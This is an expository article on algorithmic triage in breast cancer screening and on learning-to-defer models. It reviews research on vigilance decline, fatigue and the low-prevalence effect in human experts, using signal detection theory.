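# Fatigue, vigilance decline and changing human accuracy when an algorithm decides which cases people see

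## What is algorithmic triage, and what does it assume about the expert?

In algorithmic triage, an algorithm decides which cases a human expert sees, in what order, or which cases it settles alone. In content moderation, online platforms use an algorithm to filter out obvious violations, and human moderators screen the rest. Hospitals are trying triage in radiology. Designers of these systems usually assume that the expert is equally accurate all day. Research on fatigue, sustained attention and searching for rare targets gives reasons to doubt this, although findings differ on how much accuracy changes.

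Breast cancer screening provides an example of triage. In some European programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, and the vast majority are negative. A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Spain, tested an alternative on 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. An AI system sorted the examinations by risk. Those it classed as low risk counted as normal without any human reading, while two radiologists, with AI support, read the rest. The same examinations also went through ordinary double reading so that the team could compare the two strategies. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower under the AI strategy and that cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The recall rate, or the share of women called back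 for further tests, also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI strategy failed the trial's noninferiority test on recall, meaning the team could not rule out an increase larger than the margin set in advance.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands let the model decide positive cases too. In their scheme, described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the model gives each mammogram a probability of malignancy and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. When the model is confident, a low score is treated as normal and a high score leads to recall. Two radiologists read everything else. On archived examinations from Utrecht, the model decided 38% of cases alone, and the rates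 of recall (23.6 against 23.9 per 1,000) and cancer detection (6.6 against 6.7) were almost the same as under double reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a similar retrospective analysis from Norway, in which triage would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Both results are calculations on old examinations, and they assume that radiologists would read the shorter queue as well as they had read the full one.

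In such a system, the deferral rule (also called the rejector or gate) chooses whether the model or the expert decides each case. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without the expert. It was 38% in the Dutch scheme and about two-thirds in the Spanish trial. In both, the deferral rule depends only on the model's output, not on any information about the radiologist.

### The standard deferral rule

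The theory began with Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. In this setting, called rejection learning, every refusal carries the same fixed penalty c, so the best policy is to answer only when the model is at least 1 − c confident. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the expert's own error. They called the result learning to defer, in which a system is trained both to predict and to decide when to hand a case to a human expert. One of their examples is a melanoma detector that performs badly on non-pigmented melanoma. Rejection learning would pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. They also proved that rejection learning is the special case of their method in which the expert's loss is the same on every example.

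Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that later work treats as standard. A case has features x and a true label y. A classifier h predicts a label, the expert gives an answer m, and the deferral rule r equals 0 when the model decides and 1 when the expert does. The loss is the expected share of errors that the whole system makes:

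L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here 1{ } equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum is easy to find because each case contributes separately. If the model answers, it does best to name the most probable label, and its chance of error is one minus that label's probability. If the expert answers, the chance of error is one minus the expert's chance of being right on this case. The optimal rule picks the smaller of the two, so it defers when

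P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x)

that is, when the expert's chance of being right is at least the model's highest class probability. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) arrived at a close relative for the situation in which an operator fixes in advance how many cases people must take. The optimum is again a threshold rule, based on the model's and the human's errors on each case.

A real system has to estimate both sides of the inequality. Mozannar and Sontag did so by giving the network an extra class, "defer", and training it to score that class higher on examples where the expert was right. In one experiment on photographs of everyday objects and animals, a simulated expert was right 95.2% of the time and the combined system 96.3%. The model kept 52% of the cases and was right on 99.2% of them. Triage can help even when the algorithm is more accurate than the experts overall.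 *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) found that full automation was not the best policy on one such task.

### An expert without a clock

The rule's term for the expert's accuracy, P(m = y | x), can vary between kinds of image and allows for random mistakes, but it does not depend on the hour or on how many cases the expert has already seen. The training data don't include this information either. They consist of triples of features, label and expert answer, which the theory treats as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. For the experiment on photographs, Mozannar and Sontag drew the expert's answers from the pooled labels of fifty crowd workers per image, which erases any decline over a worker's session. Madras and colleagues simulated an "inconsistent" decision-maker by adding noise on some subgroups of cases, so the inconsistency depended on the kind of case and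 not on time.

Suppose a model gives its preferred label a probability of 85%, and that this figure is accurate. On such cases, the expert is right 90% of the time in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. The better policy is to defer to the expert in the morning and let the model decide in the afternoon. If half the cases arrive in each period, this policy is right 87.5% of the time. A standard system trained on data from the whole day estimates the expert's accuracy at 85%, the same as the model's. Because the system defers on ties, the expert decides every case, and overall accuracy is 85%. If all the training labels came from morning sessions, the system estimates the expert's accuracy at 90% and again defers all day, so every afternoon case goes to an expert who is five percentage points less accurate than the model.

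However, the expert's decline changes who should decide only when the model's top probability is between 80% and 90%. At 95%, the model should decide at any hour, and at 70%, the expert should. How much a service loses by ignoring the decline therefore depends on how many of its cases fall in that range and how much the expert's accuracy changes.

Theorists openly assume that the expert is fixed. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines an expert as "a fixed predictor", and *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes Mozannar and Sontag's method as one for "a single fixed expert". A few researchers have begun to drop this assumption. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) add a time index to the expert's term. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained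 Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) let the expert's accuracy depend on how many cases the system has already referred.

### Five things that people call fatigue

Both papers use the word "fatigue", which can refer to at least four conditions of the expert. People also use it for a fifth phenomenon, which is a property of the queue.

| Factor | What varies | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
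| Time on task | Minutes of unbroken work on one task | A break or a change of task |
| Cumulative workload | Cases handled since the last real rest | A real rest |
| Sleep loss | Hours slept and hours awake | Sleep |
| Time of day | The hour, and with it the body's daily rhythm | Waiting for a better hour |
| Low prevalence | The share of cases in the queue that are truly positive | A queue with more positives |

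A radiologist starting a night shift at 3 a.m. has no time on task and no workload yet, but may be short of sleep and is working when most people are in bed. An airport screener who starts fresh at nine in the morning is not tired in any sense, but if only one bag in many thousands contains a weapon, the screener may miss a larger share of weapons than if they were common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and distinguish it from the vigilance decrement, which is the fall in detections over time on a monitoring task.

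Several of these factors rise together on an ordinary working day, so comparing two times of day cannot separate their effects. Mou and colleagues motivate their method with a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Time on task or workload may explain the difference, but the two percentages are not enough to tell which. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, against a typical load of 50. A day like that is long as well as busy, and a single error is weak evidence about its cause.

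A triage system produces two of these factors itself, because every referral adds to the expert's workload and every easy negative that the model removes changes the prevalence in the remaining queue. The system can get the time of day from a clock, but it usually has no record of how the expert slept.

### Lost ability or a shifted threshold

"Accuracy", like "fatigue", needs to be used carefully. A reader can start missing cancers because scans with cancer have become harder to tell from scans without it, or because the reader now wants more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the theory in practical form.

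The theory assumes that each case gives the reader an impression of some strength, and the reader says "positive" when that strength exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Positive cases make a stronger impression on average, but the distributions for positive and negative cases overlap, so the reader misses some positive cases and calls some negative cases positive. The hit rate, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the reader calls positive. The false alarm rate is the share of negative cases that the reader calls positive, or one minus specificity.

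Put zero midway between the two distributions and measure in standard deviations. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the negatives centre on −d′/2 and the positives on +d′/2. The distance between the centres, d′ ("d prime"), is the reader's discriminability. A reader with criterion c reports everything above c. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, it follows that

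hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Researchers can calculate d′ and c from measured hit and false alarm rates. With z as the inverse of Φ, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c is −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* uses these formulas to track d′ and c separately, since either can change accuracy by itself.

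Take a rested reader with d′ = 2 and c = 0, and compare two ways in which the day might go.

| Reader | d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct, half the cases positive | Correct, 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Stricter threshold | 2.0 | 0.8 | 58% | 4% | 77% | 96% |
| Reduced ability | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 77% |

When c moves from 0 to 0.8, hits fall from 84% to 58% and false alarms from 16% to about 4%. This reader can tell positives from negatives as well as before, but is more reluctant to say "positive". The reader in the last row has lost discriminability, and both misses more positives and raises more false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, both readers score 77%, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

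At the low prevalence of a screening queue, a single accuracy figure is misleading. When one case in a hundred is positive, the reluctant reader's accuracy rises to 96%, because nearly all the cases are negative and the reader now clears nearly all of them. But the share of positives missed also rises, from 16% to 42%. A deferral rule based on overall accuracy would treat this as an improvement and send the reader more cases. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation can weigh a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm, but the standard rule comes from the simpler version, which counts every error equally. To weigh the errors differently, a system would need the expert's hit rate and false alarm rate separately.

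A change of criterion and a loss of discriminability also need different remedies. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change of criterion, and that remedies designed for it would fail if discriminability had declined. Radiologists received a remedy of this type after it emerged that they disagreed about the same X-rays partly because their criteria differed. They were told to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the positives with a high one. These instructions would not help a reader who can no longer tell a tumour from healthy tissue. That reader needs to rest or pass the case to someone else. The late-morning fall in specificity that Mou and colleagues cite could have either cause. False alarms rose from 17% to 28%, which would happen if the radiologists had lowered their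 threshold or if they had lost discriminability, and only the hit rate could help to show which.

Even when both rates are known, calculating the separation, d′, requires assuming that the two distributions are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal width as particularly doubtful. If the widths differ, d′ can change even though only the criterion has moved. A screening service that records only "recall" or "no recall" cannot test the assumption, but it could if readers graded their suspicion on a scale.

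## Why do people detect fewer signals the longer they watch?

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft missed more German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and in 1948 he published a laboratory version of the problem, the clock test. A pointer jumped round a plain white surface once a second. Every two minutes or so, it jumped twice as far, and the person watching had to press a key. Participants did this alone for up to two hours.

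According to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, observers' accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes and then declined more gradually. Broadbent (1958) reports in *Perception and Communication* that the Air Force then checked its records of submarine detections and found a similar rapid drop. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. These figures are group averages, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individual performance rarely declines this smoothly.

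Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline.

| Change to the watch | Effect |
|---|---|
| Two people alternate, half an hour each | No decline |
| A telephone call after an hour asks the watcher to do even better | Full recovery, which fades after half an hour |
| A loudspeaker message after each signal tells watchers whether they caught it | No decline over two hours |
| Benzedrine, a stimulant | No decline |
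| Dummy tablets | Usual decline |
| Instructions to be especially alert while an aircraft on a second display crosses a "danger zone" | Usual decline |

The telephone call is the most puzzling result because performance recovered for a while without any rest. The caller urged the watcher to try harder, which complicates the common summary that urging people to attend does not help. Instructions given in advance, however, had no effect. Mackworth's design cannot separate the effect of the encouragement from that of the interruption. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, adds that waiting for the call lowered performance overall.

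### Fewer hits, for which reason?

Mackworth counted hits, and a falling hit rate can mean either lower discriminability (d′) or a stricter criterion (c). In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the dispute over these explanations to two 1963 papers that reached opposite conclusions.

Broadbent and his colleague Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter over the watch while d′ stayed the same. Oddly, hits did not decline in that study, which left a gap in their evidence. J. F. Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand moved steadily, with a brief pause as the signal, and found that d′ fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, where the watcher has to choose between alternatives, so reluctance to report a signal makes no difference. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory tried again with flashes of light every 3.5 seconds, asking for a yes or no and a level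 of confidence each time, and again found no fall in d′.

One difference between the tasks was the event rate, the total number of signals and non-signals per minute. In a later experiment by J. F. Mackworth, d′ declined when non-signals came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that d′ falls only when a high event rate coincides with a "successive" task, in which the watcher must compare each event with a standard held in memory. In a "simultaneous" task, the event itself contains everything needed for the judgement.

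Parasuraman tested this with sounds played at 15 or 30 per minute. Listeners had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual in the successive task, and when a burst of noise contained a tone in the simultaneous task. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, as would happen if listeners adopted a stricter criterion. d′ also fell, but only in the fast successive task.

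A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) contradicted Parasuraman's rule. It found that d′ or a similar measure fell in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, with an average standardised effect of 0.71. The largest average, 0.91, came from seven conditions with slow, simultaneous, sensory tasks, where the rule predicts no loss. Event rate still mattered, but its effect depended on the kind of discrimination.

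The change of criterion has been less controversial. A likely reason for the change is that participants expect too many signals at first and report fewer as they learn the true rate.

### When there are almost no false alarms

Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that much of the evidence for a loss of discriminability was an artefact. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but many modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that participants make hardly any false alarms from the start. The false alarm rate cannot fall below zero, so only the hit rate falls, which lowers the calculated d′ even if participants' ability has not changed.

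The formulas for hits and false alarms can reproduce the effect. If d′ stays at 3 while c rises from 0.8 to 1.3, the hit rate falls from 76% to 58% and the underlying false alarm rate falls from 1.1% to 0.3%. In a block with 75 non-signals, that is an average of 0.8 false alarms at first and 0.2 later, so the later count will usually be zero. A false alarm rate of zero makes d′ infinite, so researchers replace it with a small value such as 1%. With 1% in both blocks, the calculated d′ falls from 3.0 to 2.5, although the watcher's ability is unchanged.

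In their own experiment, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, all the non-targets were everyday objects. For the other, some were lures, words for creatures without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers analysed all responses together, discriminability (d′) appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared only targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter but d′ did not fall.

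Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's team ignored large parts of the literature. The floor effect does not explain the 1963 results of J. F. Mackworth and Taylor well, because most of their conditions produced many false alarms and the forced-choice version did not depend on the criterion. It explains a small drop in d′ on a short, easy task much better.

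### Stretches without attention

People may also stop attending for a while, and they report nothing while they look away, daydream or doze. Jerison and Pickett suggested this in 1963, but it is hard to detect from hit and false alarm rates because it looks like a mixture of the other two explanations. If a watcher with d′ = 2 and c = 0 is inattentive for a fifth of the events, hits fall from 84% to 67% and false alarms from 16% to 13%. The formulas then give d′ = 1.6 and c = 0.35, so the watcher seems less able to tell signals from other events and more reluctant to report signals, though neither is true of the events they attended to.

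Psychometric curves can help distinguish between a stricter criterion, reduced discriminability and lapses of attention. The experimenter varies the strength of the signal and plots the share of signals that people report at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals. Reduced discriminability makes the curve less steep. Lapses of attention lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even the strongest signals.

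McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared such curves from early and late in a watch and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and poorer discriminability, with the change in criterion contributing most. Later studies using the same approach, including one by Gyles and colleagues (2023), found robust evidence only for the first two changes. In one large data set, measured sensitivity showed a highly significant decline, but when researchers fitted the curves, they found evidence for lapses instead. Discriminability therefore seems to decline in some tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other two changes.

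Lapses matter for algorithmic triage because an expert who lapses can miss even an obvious tumour, whereas a reduced ability to discriminate mostly causes errors on subtle cases. A deferral rule that keeps easy cases with the expert late in a session, on the assumption that accuracy falls only on hard ones, would not protect against lapses.

### Too much work or too little

Two main families of theories try to explain why performance declines. According to resource-depletion theories, monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity, which only rest restores. Supporters point out that performance often declines more steeply on harder tasks, and that people report stress and fatigue afterwards. According to underload theories, the task is so monotonous that the watcher gets bored, responds mindlessly or starts thinking about something else. In support of this, people report more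 off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and they sometimes do better when the task becomes more varied or engaging.

Depletion and underload theories make different predictions about an expert in a triage system. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, expect depletion to show mainly when events come quickly and underload when they come slowly. If the algorithm sends an expert a constant stream of difficult cases, depletion theories predict a decline that lasts until the expert rests, while underload theories predict little trouble as long as the cases are varied. If the algorithm settles nearly everything and the expert mostly waits, depletion theories predict that capacity will last, while underload theories predict that attention will drift and that sending the expert more cases could help.

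Neither underload nor overload explains all the evidence. One study found a marked decline in detection at low and high mental load but none at intermediate load, though Hemmerich and colleagues report that this result does not always replicate. Warm, Dember and Hancock, quoted in Gawron's *The Watching* (2019), called underload "a myth" because people find vigilance tasks demanding and frustrating. But a task can be both monotonous and demanding, so this does not rule out boredom as a cause.

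Other theories assume that capacity stays constant and that people gradually use less of it on the task. In the opportunity-cost account, the mind weighs the benefit of continuing against the value of doing or thinking about something else. A busy expert could then keep detecting signals if the work seemed worthwhile, whereas an idle expert with something better to do would decline quickly. This would also explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, which gave the watcher a reason to try harder but no rest.

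### The 2026 feedback experiments

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) used feedback to test whether people decline because their capacity runs out or because they direct more of a constant capacity to other thoughts. If capacity runs out, feedback might raise performance overall, but people should still decline at the same rate. If people are choosing where to direct their attention, feedback could reduce the decline.

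Students watched a screen on which a 0, a D or a backward D flashed for 40 milliseconds, about once a second, and pressed the space bar only for a 0. Each block had 90 characters, including 15 zeros. Both groups had a ten-second pause between blocks, when one saw an accuracy score for the block and the other saw only a countdown, so the feedback group had no extra rest.

The first experiment had 595 participants and lasted nine minutes. Without feedback, d′ fell between the first and last blocks (d_z = −0.60, meaning that the average change was 0.6 times the standard deviation of people's individual changes). With feedback, d′ barely changed (d_z = 0.04), partly because the feedback group improved straight after the first score. Measured from the second block, d′ fell in both groups (d_z = −0.50 without feedback and −0.27 with it).

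The second experiment had 99 participants and doubled the length to 18 minutes. d′ fell without feedback (d_z = −1.09) and fell less with it (d_z = −0.40). The criterion also became stricter, though less so with feedback. Robison's team replaced false alarm rates of zero with 1%, so the floor effect could have inflated the fall in d′. But the floor effect cannot easily explain the whole fall, because the false alarm rate rose slightly over the session, and a stricter criterion alone would have lowered it.

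The third experiment, with 281 students at the University of Notre Dame, did not replicate the benefit. One group received feedback throughout the 18 minutes, another only in the first half, and a third not at all. Performance declined in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Robison and colleagues found that these students had scored much higher on reasoning tests than those in the first experiment. In the combined data, feedback helped low scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. This analysis was unplanned, and the third experiment took place at a different university, so reasoning ability is only a possible explanation.

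The first two results are hard to explain with a simple depletion theory. However, feedback may persuade people to use more of a shrinking supply of mental resources, which would hide the loss for a while, and eighteen minutes may be too short to rule this out. It is also unclear how feedback works, since in the third experiment it didn't change how motivated people said they were.

### From flashes to images that stay on screen

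A radiologist's work differs from these laboratory tasks in several ways, one of which is that the laboratory signals are usually brief. Broadbent describes an experiment in which Fraser asked people to spot an occasional circle of unusual size in a series. Detections declined over the session when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. In Broadbent's own test with twenty dials, a dangerous reading stayed in place until the watcher reacted, and reactions were no slower at the end than at the beginning.

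Adams, however, found no significant effect of signal duration on the decline. On Mackworth's simulated radar screen, echoes lasted four seconds and detections still fell. Broadbent's explanation was that the echoes could appear in many places, so the watcher could look at each place only part of the time. A mammogram stays on screen for as long as the reader wants, but the reader has to search it, as the watcher had to search the radar screen, and can move on without having looked at the right spot.

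Most participants are also novices. Robison's students, for example, had 48 practice trials. Gawron reports that detection declines much more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, possibly because training accustoms new operators to frequent signals. In another experiment, several hundred practice trials made detection automatic, and it then remained stable throughout the session. Reading a scan never becomes as automatic as recognising a familiar character, so experience may protect radiologists less than this result suggests.

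Peter Hancock argues that laboratory experiments cause the decline in detection by forcing people to keep a watch they did not choose. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people doing military surveillance also detect fewer signals over time. Clinical data are needed to determine whether radiologists do too.

Control over pace may be the most important difference. People do better on vigilance tasks when they decide when the next item appears. In Robison's experiments, someone whose mind wandered for ten seconds missed nine or ten characters, probably including one or two targets. A radiologist whose mind wanders for ten seconds can return to the same image, so the lapse may only delay the reading.

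## Why are rare targets missed more often?

Even with unlimited time, a radiologist has to decide when to stop looking at an image. People stop searching sooner, and miss a larger share of targets, when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search displays for a target, with no time limit. When the researchers cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

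In most laboratory searches, half the displays contain a target. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) notes that in North American breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. Particular signs of cancer are even rarer. For example, architectural distortion appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) studied very rare targets using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game whose players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in only 27% of those cases. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the detection rate was 92%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players get less practice recognising rare items, so unfamiliarity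 may explain part of the gap.

Some misses in these experiments happen because people press the "no" key after a long run of "no" answers, even though they have seen the target. Many experimenters therefore let participants correct their previous answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) did so and found that people still often missed some types of rare target.

### When to say "yes" and when to stop

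In 2010 Wolfe and Van Wert proposed a model in which the searcher repeats a short cycle:

1. Look at one item and judge how strongly it resembles a target. If the evidence exceeds the identification threshold, answer "yes".
2. If it does not, consider how long the search has lasted. If the time exceeds the quitting threshold, answer "no".
3. Otherwise, move to another item and start again.

When targets become rare, people demand more evidence before they answer "yes" and spend less time before they answer "no". They can therefore miss a target by looking at it and rejecting it, or by never reaching it. Both changes also reduce false alarms, because people accept fewer doubtful items and inspect fewer of them.

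It is less clear how much each threshold contributes. If people missed rare targets mainly because they quit early, slowing them down should help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) recounts that Wolfe's team tried this in 2007 and detection did not improve. In another experiment, however, a forced delay did reduce the shift in criterion. Becker and colleagues (2024) concluded that quitting thresholds do not explain why people miss rare targets more often when they search moving displays.

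The model also assumes that people who find nothing always answer "no", which leaves a gap when targets are common. Peltier and Becker (2017) point out in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information* that false alarms are very common when most displays contain a target. People who have found nothing may then guess "yes".

A stricter criterion is not necessarily a mistake. In signal detection theory, a person who wants to make as few errors as possible, and counts every error equally, should set the criterion at

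c = ln[(1 − π) / π] / d′

where π is the prevalence. With d′ = 2, the best criterion is 0 at a prevalence of 50% and 2.3 at 1%. At 2.3 the person would catch only 10% of the targets but would raise almost no false alarms, and the total number of errors would be as low as possible. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% goes back to 0. People who become more reluctant as targets become rare are therefore moving in a sensible direction for many everyday judgements, but in the wrong direction for a task in which misses cost far more than false alarms.

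### Mammograms slipped into routine work

Students searching for letters have little at stake, so the effect might disappear among professionals doing their own job. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in the breast screening service of a large academic hospital, using planted cases (cases with a known answer inserted into real work).

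Birdwell, a radiologist, selected 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed a cancer. Some of these 50 were the images on which screening had found the disease. Others were taken one or two years earlier, and a reader had passed them as normal although the lesion was visible in retrospect. The other 50 mammograms came from women who had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The team gave every case a fictitious name, date of birth and record number, and added the cases to the ordinary workload over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience took part, and each planted case went to one of them. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it, and none reported recognising one.

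Nine months after the last planted case, six of the fourteen readers reviewed all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew they were in a study, and half the cases were now positive.

| | Routine work, about 1% positive | Laboratory session, 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in routine work, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because the table's laboratory figures exclude cases the same radiologist had already seen in the clinic.

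As expected, the formulas for d′ and c give a higher criterion in the clinic (0.16) than in the laboratory (−0.28). They also give a lower d′ in the clinic (1.4 against 1.8), but this difference could easily be chance because there were only 50 positive and 50 negative clinic readings. Treating fourteen radiologists with different criteria as one observer also tends to lower the calculated d′. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change radiologists' ability to separate positive from negative cases. Their later analysis of the same data found a change in confidence ratings that fits a shift in criterion.

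The main weakness of the experiment is that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients. But a false alarm in the laboratory does not lead to a biopsy, so radiologists there may have felt freer to report doubtful findings. Varying only prevalence is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening cases had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% would require thousands of normal mammograms. Fatigue is a poor explanation for the difference, since the radiologists missed fewer cancers in a three-hour session of 100 cases than in their usual work.

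The team chose the cases for the study, so the 30% is not the hospital's ordinary miss rate. Extrapolating from 50 selected cancers at one hospital, the researchers suggested in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

### The size of the shift

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 effects from 29 publications on visual search. Each effect compared a low target prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with a medium one of 40% to 60%. The analysis did not include Evans and colleagues' mammogram experiment, so that experiment is separate evidence.

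On average, the criterion was much stricter when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Here g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and a difference of 0.8 counts as large in psychology. Discriminability did not change reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Results varied a good deal between studies, and the predicted range for the criterion shift in a new study is −3.50 to −0.10.

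The size of the shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport screeners), or between medical images and simulated baggage. It grew by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions. However, most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, the range typical of cancer screening.

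Some evidence also suggests that the average is too large. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, as happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely cause. They also left out more than half of about 140 eligible effects because the publications did not contain enough data. Missing studies could change the size of the average considerably, but only a very large number of studies with very different results could reverse its direction.

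### Feedback makes the shift larger

In many of these experiments, the computer tells participants after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was 0.97 larger in such experiments than in those without feedback, although the confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "no" was correct, so people learn to expect another "no". A summary after each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from a single publication.

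Radiologists and baggage screeners rarely learn straight away whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in such workplaces. Yet Evans and colleagues found a large difference in a clinic where radiologists got no routine feedback, possibly because experienced radiologists already know that cancer is rare. Cox and colleagues (2021) found that, without feedback, small differences in the initial instructions had a major effect on how people searched, so expectations can come from sources other than feedback.

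### When a category widens instead

Without feedback, rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became less common for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The judgments of participants who continued to see the original mixture did not change in this way.

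People still widened their definition of blue when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were paid to keep their standard constant. They narrowed it when blue dots became more common. Definitions also widened in more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

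Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, produced both effects with the same dots. Participants judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and in each series the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. As blue dots became rarer, participants became more reluctant to answer "blue" when they received feedback and more willing when they did not. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others hardly changed in either case, and a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results.

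Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to behave consistently, but that what they can monitor depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they can track only their own answers. When blue dots become rare, they notice that they are saying "blue" less often, wonder whether they have become too strict, and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they can also track their errors. Most errors are false alarms when blue dots are rare, so they say "blue" less. Experience with feedback also carried over in the experiment with shapes, where people who had the feedback series first did not widen the category afterwards.

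The widening seems to occur mainly when people judge a single visible item on a continuous scale. In searches, removing feedback usually weakens or eliminates the low-prevalence effect but does not reverse it.

| Task | With feedback after each answer | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target among other items | Strong shift towards "no" | Weaker shift towards "no" on average |
| Spotting road hazards | Shift towards "no" | No reliable shift |
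| Identifying cancerous blood cells | Shift towards "no" | No reliable shift |
| Judging skin lesions | Shift towards "no" | Weak shift towards "yes" |
| Judging coloured dots | Shift towards "no" | Shift towards "yes" |

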